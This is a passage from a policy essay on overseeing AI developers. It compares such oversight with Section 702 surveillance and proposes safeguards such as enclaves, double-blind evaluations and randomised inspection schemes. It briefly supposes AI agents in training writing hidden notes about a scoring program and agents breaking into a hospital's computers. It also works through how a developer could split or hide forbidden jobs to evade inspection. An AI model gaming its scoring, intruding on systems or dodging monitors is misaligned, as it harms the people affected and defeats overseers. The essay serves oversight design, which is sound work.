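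Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, nearly 580 times as many as under the probable-cause rules. ODNI says Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, because analysts must give written reasons for each address or number. But those reasons need not include wrongdoing, so an agency can target a law-abiding foreign engineer if it expects the engineer's messages to contain foreign intelligence.

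The agencies also collect messages from everyone who writes to a target, including Americans. Nobody has published a recent total, but Goitein estimates that the agencies now collect closer to a billion internet transactions a year, based on a figure of more than 250 million in 2011 and the growth in targets since then.

### Searches for Americans

Most of the controversy in the United States is about what happens to messages after they are collected. The FBI can search its share of the messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant if it has a specific factual basis for expecting to find foreign intelligence. In 2025, its share covered about 3% of the targets.

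The FBI broke this rule on a large scale. A court opinion from April 2022, which the government released a year later, described a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries", according to EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023). Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* counts up to 278,000 improper searches. The FBI had searched for people at the George Floyd protests, suspects in the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms in the donor query had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search. Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) reports that FBI officials blamed a misunderstanding with Justice Department lawyers and said they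 had already fixed the problems.

The official figures have improved a lot since then. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives these totals for FBI searches about US persons:

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The government also reports that 98.9% of the searches it reviewed followed the rules. If that rate applied to all 7,413 searches in 2025, about 80 broke them.

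However, the figures omit searches made by one method. Goitein explains that the FBI did not track or audit these searches, so nobody knows how many there were or how many were improper. According to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), the FISA court ruled in March 2026 that filtering a foreign target's messages to show only those involving an American is in effect a search for that American. The opinion is classified, but Wyden (2026), a senator who has read it, wrote to colleagues that it describes serious abuses.

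AI companies could make the same mistake when they count how often their employees read users' chats. If a company logged only searches for a named user, an employee could filter a million flagged conversations down to one user's and read them without appearing in the log.

Even a warrant requirement can fail if nobody enforces it. From 2018 to 2024, the law required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations. Goitein told the Senate that the bureau never complied.

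### After the lapse of Section 702

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026. The House had voted 235–191 in April to renew it until 2029, but in June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Collection continues because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, existing court orders stay in force until they run out, which critics calculate will happen on 17 March 2027. After that, an agency that wants a foreigner's messages from an American provider will generally need an individual order based on probable cause.

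Administration officials want Congress to renew the law before Democrats take control in January, because the new majority would probably demand a warrant for searches about Americans (Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026)). As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to add a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A federal trial court has held that the Constitution requires such a warrant (Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*), but agencies have not generally adopted that rule. None of these proposals would protect foreigners.

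The government has a serious case for renewing Section 702. By its account, over 60% of the intelligence briefing that the president receives each day draws on Section 702 material (Michigan Public, 2026). That figure is weak evidence of results, though, because a source can appear in many briefings without changing what anyone does.

### Whether mass collection worked

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members could read classified files, applied a harder test to another programme, the NSA's collection of records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Over seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect.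 He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him without them.

Two of the board's five members opposed its call to end the programme. Records can save investigators time by ruling out suspects, and a programme might help stop a future attack even if it has never stopped one before. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015.

Later in 2014, the board judged Section 702 much more favourably and found that it had helped agencies discover and disrupt specific plots. Section 702 began with chosen targets and produced better results than the other programme, which covered nearly everyone. However, the two programmes also differed in many other ways, including that Section 702 collects what people say.

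The board's standard should also apply to AI companies. OpenAI's scan detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack, but by that standard the detection produced no result, because no warning reached the police. A company that reports how many accounts it flags should also report how often a flag led someone to prevent harm.

### Measuring a chilling effect

The best-known evidence that surveillance discourages lawful behaviour comes from Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, based on a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security had used to monitor social media. In an interrupted time series analysis, he checked whether the trend in monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 changed in June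 2013, when newspapers published Snowden's documents.

Views of these articles fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the measure. They had been rising before June 2013 and kept falling afterwards. Penney found no comparable change in views of articles on less sensitive subjects, so a general decline in Wikipedia reading is unlikely to explain the drop.

The study has weaknesses. Nobody randomly assigned readers to learn about surveillance, and interest in terrorism depends heavily on the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew many readers to these pages, and their numbers would have fallen by summer anyway. Penney left the article on Hamas out of part of the analysis because fighting in Gaza had caused large swings in its readership. The data also cannot show where readers lived or why they stopped. Catherine Tucker and Alex Marthews found a smaller fall in Google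 searches that people thought likely to get them into trouble with the government. This makes a chilling effect more believable but leaves its size uncertain.

OpenAI or Anthropic could run a better study than Penney's with records they already hold. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, millions of people learned from news reports that OpenAI's staff had read a user's chats and debated calling the police. OpenAI could check whether lawful questions about violence, suicide or mental illness became rarer in the following months, compared with questions about cooking. Automated summaries would be enough, so no employee would have to read the chats.

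### The analogy point by point

How oversight compares with surveillance depends on who is watching whom. The table's middle column covers a regulator or outside evaluator examining a large developer, and the last column covers the developer's own monitoring of people.

| | State surveillance | Outside oversight of a large developer | A developer's monitoring of staff and users |
|---|---|---|---|
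| Individuals or companies | Mostly individuals | A company, though its records mention employees | Individuals |
| Power of the watched party | Very little | Money, lawyers and often more expertise than the regulator | Little, apart from quitting or closing an account |
| Consent | None | Given to evaluators by contract; not needed for legal duties | Given through contracts and terms that few people can negotiate |
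| People exposed | 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, plus everyone who wrote to them | Few, if the inspector reads only training records; thousands, if the inspector reads staff messages | Thousands of staff and many millions of users |
| Secrecy | Usually secret, often permanently | The company knows, even if a visit is unannounced | People may know the policy but not whether anyone has read their messages |
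| Penalties | Prison, deportation or a place on a watchlist | Fines, or delay of a product | Dismissal, a closed account or a visit from the police |
| Ability to contest | Poor | Good, with lawyers and access to courts | Poor, and usually only afterwards |

Surveillance is hard to contest largely because it is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 from lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. An AI developer that receives a letter from the European Commission can use the letter to prove that it is being overseen.

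### Staff, users and independent researchers

In the table, monitoring of staff and users (last column) is much closer to state surveillance (first column) than to the middle column, so staff and users would benefit most from the limits on state surveillance. An employee whose manager asks for her unlocked phone can lose her income, and she may never learn which messages led investigators to her. Requiring investigators to suspect her in particular and to get approval from someone outside their team would give her some of the protection that a wiretap order gives a suspect.

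Users need protection from the state as well as from the company. In 2024 Congress widened Section 702 to cover almost any service provider with access to equipment that stores or transmits communications. A company that stores chatbot conversations probably qualifies, so intelligence agencies could demand a foreign user's chats while orders under Section 702 remain in effect. A regulator's promise to use such records only for safety would not stop another agency from demanding them. The longer a company stores conversations for its own checks, the more of them governments can demand.

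AI has also removed a practical limit on mass surveillance, the need for a person to read the results. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports that more than two dozen civil liberties groups warned in November that AI tools make it cheaper for the government to compile and analyse Americans' data. An AI company's security team has the same tools and far fewer people to search.

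Independent researchers are in a weaker position than staff in some respects. A graduate student who tests a chatbot for dangerous answers has no employment contract or union, and the company can see everything she types into it. It could look through her account to learn what she plans to publish. Under a treaty banning some AI research, a government might also watch her because of what she knows how to do. She should have at least as much protection as an ordinary user, and the company should have to show evidence of abuse before it examines her work.

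### Training records of a large company

The comparison with surveillance is weakest for records of how a company trained its models. A log of computing jobs doesn't describe anyone's private life. The company can afford to challenge an excessive demand, usually knows it is being monitored, and risks a fine instead of prison. A corporation also has a weaker claim to privacy than a person, as the US Supreme Court has recognised in its decisions on business inspections.

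In the hypothetical training run, copies of a model wrote the notes in the shared folder, so an inspector who read them would not invade any person's privacy. The company might lose a trade secret. That risk is a good reason to restrict what the inspector may publish, but a poor reason to keep the inspector out until something goes wrong.

Training records can still contain personal information. Engineers write comments in code, and companies sometimes train models on users' conversations. An inspector with complete access to those conversations could read more private thoughts than most intelligence agencies collected by tapping phones. That would be surveillance of the company's customers, so the stricter limits should apply to that part of the records.

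The size of the company also matters. A three-person start-up may keep its founders' medical appointments and its training logs on the same laptop, and it cannot pay lawyers to dispute every request.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the strongest general argument for watching people who have done nothing wrong. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventions to balls that humanity keeps drawing from an urn and cannot put back. Most have been beneficial and some harmful, but none has yet destroyed the civilisation that drew it.

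Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, some would have used one, out of hatred, madness or a wish to extort money, and punishing them afterwards would not have saved the cities they destroyed. A civilisation that discovered such a technology could survive only if it could stop nearly every attempt in advance, and monitoring that began only after someone came under suspicion would start too late.

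Bostrom describes a system that this might require, in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would analyse the recordings, and officers would look at anything suspicious. He thinks governments should take seriously the possibility of needing such a system, and perhaps prepare the means to introduce it quickly. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that governments should build the system now.

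Even a very good system might not be good enough. Suppose 100 people in the world were preparing such a bomb and the software had a 99% chance of catching each of them. The chance of catching all 100 would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. If the software also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people each time it checked everyone.

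Mass surveillance could itself cause a catastrophe. A government that could see every conversation could find its opponents before they organised, so a dictator who took over the system might never lose power. Bostrom acknowledges this danger but argues that a world where a bomb was easy to make might be worse still. His argument holds for the world he imagines, but it does not show that ours is like it.

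Like other arguments for overseeing lawful activity, this one has no obvious limit unless its supporters specify the danger. Anyone who wants universal monitoring should also have to show that the dangerous invention is near and that restricting dangerous materials and knowledge, an alternative Bostrom himself discusses, would not work.

Controlling the ingredients of frontier AI still looks possible because only a few companies have enough chips to train a leading model. If a home computer could train one, Bostrom's argument would apply more directly. His argument therefore supports effective oversight of those few developers now, but not searches of their employees' phones, which would do little to stop someone else from training a model at home.

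### When a government dislikes a company

A government can use oversight to punish a company for its politics. This danger is different from a loss of privacy. Large companies have good reason to fear it because their wealth makes them attractive targets.

Requiring suspicion before monitoring an AI developer gives limited protection, because a regulator with valid grounds to investigate can still use the investigation to suppress speech. In 2018, after a school shooting in Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, was investigating insurance endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. Some of that insurance broke state law. The NRA alleged that Vullo offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously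 that the allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An appeals court later decided that Vullo was immune from the lawsuit because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

Vullo had evidence of real violations, so a rule requiring suspicion would not have stopped her. She allegedly abused her power by choosing whom to pursue and what to demand in return for leniency. New York's new office for overseeing AI developers will belong to the same Department of Financial Services. An official there could investigate a developer for a real breach and hint that the department would overlook it if the company dropped a critical report or changed how its chatbot discussed the governor.

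In the federal government, Jay Clayton helps run Section 702 as director of national intelligence and signed the request to renew it. He also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which is deciding how AI companies should report incidents. An AI company that argued with the Force would be opposing an official whose agencies could also demand its foreign users' messages. Clayton might never mix the two roles, but the company could not easily check, and that uncertainty might lead it to comply more than the law requires.

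Routine inspection of every developer on the same terms would make this kind of pressure harder to apply, though officials would still have discretion over follow-up visits and penalties. If they had to give written reasons for each extra demand, a court could compare how they treated a friendly company and a hostile one.

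## Safeguards on what monitors may see, keep and use

Monitors who may examine lawful work also need rules about what they open, what they keep and how they use it. An inspector who gives written reasons for each extra demand could still read an engineer's medical messages, keep a copy and tell her manager about them.

Suppose a government agency visits the developer in the hypothetical training run to find out whether agents in training can reach outside networks. The agency does not suspect a violation.

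### Deciding what monitors may open

The agency should start with a written scope that names the systems, the period and the question. For this visit, it might cover "network connections made by training agents in March and April, and the settings that control them". The company can then refuse a request for salary records without an argument. But whoever drafts the scope has to know what to look for, and nobody at the agency knows about the shared folder.

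Charnock and colleagues therefore want agreements with evaluators to include a way to request more access when something unexpected turns up. They warn that the work may stall while the company considers each request, and that hasty approval can expose a sensitive system before anyone has protected it. A deadline for replies, perhaps two working days, would limit delays.

Someone outside the inspecting team should decide whether to grant deeper access. This could be a judge for an agency, or a neutral person chosen in advance for a private evaluator. The inspectors would not need evidence of a breach. For example, they would have enough reason to look inside a folder if the connection logs showed agents repeatedly opening it and the company had not mentioned it.

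Independent approval takes time and can become a formality. The FISA court rejected only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although officials often rewrote or withdrew weak ones before it ruled. A judge who hears only from the inspector will rarely find a reason to refuse, so the company should normally have a chance to reply.

Staged access means starting with the least revealing check and going deeper only if questions remain. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on work by Apollo, suggest that evaluators could first write tests for the developer to run on its own unfinished models, and later inspect the training process directly. They add that the practice tasks used in training are sensitive mainly in bulk, so a small sample reveals much less than the full set. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), for which the British think tank RUSI consulted 39 experts,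 offers an "Access–Risk Matrix" for judging the risks of different types of access.

A developer that runs the early tests itself could choose a version of the model that behaves well. Staging also fails when the shallow checks miss a problem. For example, the agents' notes might never affect a test result, so nobody would ask to see the folder. Inspectors should choose a few deeper checks at random, even when they find nothing unusual in the earlier stages.

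Monitoring organisations can also restrict what their own staff see. Apollo Research's *Our norms* commits staff to "least privilege", which means sharing sensitive information with as few people as is practical. But fewer colleagues can then spot a mistake in the analysis.

### Handling material outside the inquiry

A filter team reads the material before the inspectors do and removes anything legally privileged, personal or unrelated. Its members take no part in the inquiry and may not discuss what they removed. American prosecutors use such teams when they seize a lawyer's emails, and merging companies use similar "clean teams" to compare prices that their sales staff may not yet share.

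The separation has to be carried out in practice. In 2004, federal agents investigating steroids had a warrant for the drug-test results of ten baseball players, but the computer files also contained results for hundreds of others. The warrant required computer specialists to separate the relevant records, but the lead investigator looked through the files himself, and the government used what he found to seek more warrants. A federal appeals court later upheld orders to return the other players' records.

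A filter team at an AI company would need to understand training runs, or it might discard the message that explained the notes. People with that knowledge are scarce, and the inquiry needs them too. The company's lawyers could do the filtering more cheaply, but they would have a reason to remove embarrassing material. A neutral team is better, provided it lists each removal by type, such as "two messages about an employee's health", so that inspectors can challenge any removal that looks suspicious.

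Retention limits require monitors to delete material after a set period, for example 90 days after their final report, so that a thief, a court or another agency can obtain less. But an inspector may not understand a strange note until a year later, after seeing a similar one at another company, and by then the first note would be gone. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party holds an evaluator's notes so that the developer cannot destroy them and the evaluator cannot browse them without a reason. Deletion rules cannot erase what evaluators remember, so contracts also restrict which jobs they can take next.

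Monitors will still learn things they were not looking for. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff may accidentally reveal out-of-scope information, including worries they have not raised with their managers. A rule on incidental information should forbid monitors from passing it on or using it to start a new inquiry, because engineers would otherwise have good reason to avoid inspectors. For example, an inspector who learned that an engineer was applying for jobs elsewhere could not tell anyone.

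The rule needs an exception for grave danger. If an inspector reads a message in which an employee threatens to shoot a colleague, or finds that a model has just given a customer working instructions for a biological weapon, the inspector should not stay silent. The exception could let an inspector who has specific evidence of a serious threat to life warn someone able to stop it, sharing only the details that person needs. The inspector would then have to explain the decision in writing to the independent authority within a day.

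The exception is hard to word. At a company where staff routinely discuss catastrophic risks, an exception for any "serious risk" could cover many of their conversations. But one that required proof of imminent harm could lead to a repeat of OpenAI's mistake before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Ordinary lawbreaking is more than a private matter but less than a grave danger. If an inspector came across signs of tax fraud by the company, a sensible compromise would be to let the independent authority decide whether to refer it. The rule should not override any legal right the inspector has to report wrongdoing.

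### Keeping track of what monitors do

Software can record which files a monitor opened, when, and for what stated reason. Charnock and colleagues note that such logs can reveal deliberate misuse as well as scope creep, where evaluators drift beyond the agreed review. Logging is easy, but it achieves little unless somebody reads the logs. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general described 12 cases to Senator Grassley, spanning roughly a decade, in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. Several had looked up partners or former partners. Audits uncovered some of the cases, but others came to light only because the employee confessed.

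In *Patel*, hotels won the right to contest a search before suffering a penalty. That right should also protect people named in a company's records. Objections slow an inquiry, so the company should have to preserve the disputed records until the decision. An employee cannot contest a search she never hears about, so monitors who read her messages should tell her afterwards, unless that would ruin an open investigation.

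Public counts of searches let outsiders see whether an exceptional power has become routine. The FBI's figures omitted searches made by filtering, so the rule should define a search by what the monitor learns about a person or company, whatever method the software uses. The published figures should count automated checks, human reviews and full inspections separately, and show how many of each found a problem. With only ten developers, a small total could identify one of them. Publishing after a delay would reduce the harm to a company that turned out to have done nothing wrong.

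An expiry date ends the permission to monitor unless someone renews it and explains why, which forces the agency to show what it has found. But an uncooperative developer could delay its answers until the permission ran out, so the countdown should pause while the developer still has documents to give the inspectors. Legislators should also state whether existing orders end on the same date, because collection under Section 702 continues even though the section expired in June 2026.

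### Structured transparency

All these rules depend on people following them, but technical tools can prevent some breaches by giving monitors an answer without showing them the underlying records. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites Carly Tryens, writing for the AI auditing institute AVERI, who complains that audit rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. She favours a "technology-enabled middle ground between 'share everything' and 'share nothing'".

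This approach is known as structured transparency. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* dates the framework to 2020. OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data without handing it over. The framework has five parts, which a government checking a cap on training could apply as follows:

- **Input privacy:** The government learns whether a computing job broke the cap without seeing the developer's code.
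- **Output privacy:** Nobody can work backwards from the answer to the code.
- **Input verification:** The government can check that the job's records are genuine.
- **Output verification:** Both sides can check that the agreed program produced the answer.
- **Flow governance:** Neither side can change the arrangement alone.

To protect output privacy, the arrangement has to limit the number of questions a government can ask as well as the length of each answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities (2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576), so a government that could ask unlimited narrow questions might reconstruct a secret training method.

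### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two organisations that do not trust each other can use one.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise a genuine chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The chip also signs a "hash", a short fingerprint of the running software. Both organisations compare this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use, and send in their secrets only if the two match. When the enclave stops, it destroys the temporary key.

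Each side can also black out parts of its own code if a checking tool confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial on a commercial model in August. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unpublished prompts about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The arrangement hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

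The protection was weaker than the term "double-blind" suggests. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code or confine it to approved functions, because replacing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew and accepted this. In addition, an enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against them. In this trial, the cloud provider was Google, which also supplied the service that verified the software's fingerprint. AVERI therefore still had to trust the company it was testing, though less than if it had sent the prompts through Google's ordinary service for customers, where Google could read them.

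The trial was a clear advance on an earlier one. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test that OpenMined worked on with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The test used GPT-2, which was already public, as a stand-in model, and Trask and colleagues report that the test data consisted of five rows.

Model size is still an obstacle. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, and current enclaves are typically unsuitable for them. The Gemini trial used a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a four-terabyte model would need at least 50 of these chips to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters of chips next.

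They estimate the extra computing at less than 5%, citing a 2023 article from Nvidia, which makes the chips. In their experience, the main bottleneck was the staff time needed for legal agreements and code review. A regulator could spread that work across developers by using one standard contract and one approved program for all of them.

### Questions about records that nobody hands over

The Gemini trial tested a model, but similar software can answer questions about a company's internal data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a project in which outside researchers examined whether the algorithms of Dailymotion, a video platform, favoured sexually suggestive videos. The company put its data on a secure server and gave the researchers made-up data so that they could write their program. Dailymotion then reviewed the program and let it run on the real data. The researchers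 found no disproportionate promotion of such videos.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* reports a demonstration with the research group EleutherAI in which outside evaluators could query a private set of training data. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to research such methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

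OpenMined has also published proposals for embedded assessments, which Charnock and colleagues cite among recent work on piloting them. With OpenMined's software, an evaluator inside a developer might write a program that counts how many notes in the shared folder mention the scoring program. The developer would check the code, and only the count would leave the building. The evaluator's colleagues outside could then help with the analysis without receiving the notes.

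In the Dailymotion project, the company could refuse any question. That is acceptable for voluntary research, but in a legal inspection a neutral authority should rule on refusals. The method also reveals only what somebody thinks to ask about.

### Cryptographic proofs about training

A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model produced an answer while keeping its weights secret. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that generating such a proof used to take many orders of magnitude longer than producing the answer, but that researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years. Proving a whole training run would be much harder, because it involves vastly more computing than one answer.

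Spot checks can verify a training record with less computation. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and immediately gives the inspector a fingerprint of each copy, which makes later changes detectable. The inspector picks a few intervals at random and repeats the training from one copy to the next. The result should closely match the saved copy, though chips can round numbers differently and cause small, innocent discrepancies.

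If a run had 1,000 intervals, repeating ten would take about 1% of the original computing. If the developer had falsified 50 intervals, the inspector would have about a 40% chance of choosing at least one of them (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). The inspector would need the weights and data for the repeated intervals, so the repeat would have to run in an enclave or on a machine that both sides trusted.

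Neither method can show that a developer has declared all its training runs, because a company could supply a perfect record of one run and hide another. Challenging randomly chosen chips, as Belfield describes, would help because a chip that fails to respond in time may be running undeclared work.

### Automated reviewers

An AI model could also read a company's records and report only whether it found a violation, as in the code reviews that Scher proposes. The two sides would still need a way to check its warnings.

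*Auditor in a box* treats this as both a procedural and a technical problem. The two sides have to agree on what the automated auditor should do and what happens when it is wrong. The same questions arise whether METR is auditing a friendly company or two hostile governments are checking on each other.

One answer is to test the reviewer beforehand on examples of permitted and forbidden code from each side, and to show both sides the error rates. If the reviewer later flagged a real program, the company could ask a neutral expert to read only that program. Only the expert, not the inspectors, would then see the trade secret, and a false warning would not count against the company. The two sides would have to repeat the test often, because a reviewer trained on last year's methods might not recognise this year's.

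### A graduated scheme with numbers

A hypothetical example shows how several of these safeguards could work together. In it, a law caps the computing power a company may use to train a model. One developer runs 10,000 computing jobs a month, most of them small experiments or routine data processing.

1. Software compares each job's declared purpose with the chips, time and network traffic it used. It flags 100 jobs.
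2. A random draw adds 50 of the remaining 9,900. Inspectors see a short summary of each of the 150 jobs and compare it with the measurements.
3. If the summary and the measurements do not match, the inspectors may ask an independent authority to let them open that job's full records, including its code.

People therefore see information about at most 1.5% of the jobs. If three of the 150 showed a mismatch, the inspectors would open full records for 0.03% of all jobs. Belfield has proposed anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, which could supply the measurements for the first step.

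The scheme requires no suspicion for an automated check or a short summary, but it requires specific evidence before anyone reads the company's code. That evidence need not prove a violation, since a mismatch may turn out to be a clerical error.

Now suppose the developer splits forbidden training into 20 jobs a month, each small enough to escape the automated check. Each of those jobs has a 50 in 9,900 chance of selection. The chance that the draw hits at least one is:

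1 − (1 − 50/9,900)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 10%

If the developer continues for a year, the chance rises to about 70%. The table shows the effect of changing the size of the draw, assuming each human review takes two hours.

| Jobs drawn at random each month | Share of jobs that people see | Chance of a hit in a month | Chance of a hit in a year | Review hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 200 |
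| 10 | 1.1% | 2% | 22% | 220 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 10% | 70% | 300 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 18% | 91% | 400 |
| 200 | 3.0% | 34% | 99% | 600 |
| 500 | 6.0% | 65% | More than 99.9% | 1,200 |

Doubling the draw from 50 to 100 seems worthwhile. It exposes another 0.5% of jobs but cuts the chance of missing a year-long violation from 30% to 9%. It also raises the monthly chance of a hit clearly above the 10% that deterred violations in the earlier inspection-game example, while a draw of 50 falls just short of that level.

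Whether to go further depends on how quickly the forbidden work could do harm. A yearly detection rate gives little assurance if a dangerous model can be finished in two months. A run that short would have about an 18% chance of a hit with a draw of 50, 56% with 200 and 87% with 500.

These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every forbidden job they see. If they recognised only 60% of them, a draw of 50 would have about a 6% chance of catching the developer in a month and a 52% chance in a year. Better training for inspectors would then help as much as a larger draw, without exposing more of the company's work.

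Random selection that gives every job an equal chance is also unlikely to find one large job. If the developer hid a single forbidden job among the 9,900, a draw of 50 would have a 0.5% chance of including it. The agency could give larger jobs a better chance of selection. If it made 50 draws in proportion to the computing each job used, a job that took 1% of the total would have about a 39% chance of being selected. The agency should keep some equal-chance draws, because a developer who knew the weighting would split its work into small pieces.

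The lottery must be held after the jobs finish, using random numbers that neither side controls. The list must also be complete, because the lottery cannot select a job that the developer left off. To check this, inspectors would need to compare the list with the data centre's electricity use and chip activity.

The scheme would probably miss the agents' notes. If the hypothetical run stayed under the cap and the company had declared it correctly, the summary would match the measurements and nobody would open the folder. Finding lawful but worrying behaviour would take a different check, such as asking which runs let agents write to one another, or allowing an evaluator to follow up an odd remark.

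### Who checks the monitors

Someone besides the inspectors should review their inspections. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff of an evaluation organisation who are not embedded at the developer could periodically review the findings. This may catch an evaluator who has grown too friendly with the company, but colleagues may be slow to accuse one another of snooping. An outside auditor would be a better choice to examine the search logs.

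The auditor could also sample searches at random. If an inspector made ten improper searches a month and the auditor examined 5% of all searches, the auditor would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one improper search within a month and a 95% chance within six months. To judge a search, the auditor would need to see the inspector's stated reason and some of the material, so auditing exposes private information to one more person.

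Once an inquiry has closed, the company should normally receive the log of what the inspectors opened, because it has its own reasons to look for overreach. Giving it the log earlier would reveal the inspectors' line of inquiry. Employees whose private messages the inspectors read should hear about it separately, because their employer may not complain on their behalf.

The response to a breach should depend on whether it was deliberate. An inspector who opens the wrong folder by mistake should close it, report the error and delete any copies. One who deliberately looks up a former partner, or sells a training method to a competitor, should lose access permanently and may face prosecution. The agency or evaluation organisation should also have to tell the people affected and compensate them for any harm.

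Deciding what to do with improperly obtained information is harder. If monitors could use whatever they found by breaking the rules, the rules would lose much of their force. The EU's Court of Justice took this view when it annulled the later inspections of Deutsche Bahn. But suppose an inspector improperly opens a file and learns that AI agents are about to break into a hospital's computers. The agency should be able to warn the hospital and stop the agents, but not use the file to fine the developer.

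A breach by one inspector should not end the oversight. If a developer could expel an entire evaluation team over one mistake, it would have a reason to look for mistakes whenever a critical report was due. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on the terms for revoking access. Those terms could let the developer suspend the inspector immediately, while a neutral authority decides whether the inspector's organisation may send a replacement. The developer would have to preserve its records in the meantime.
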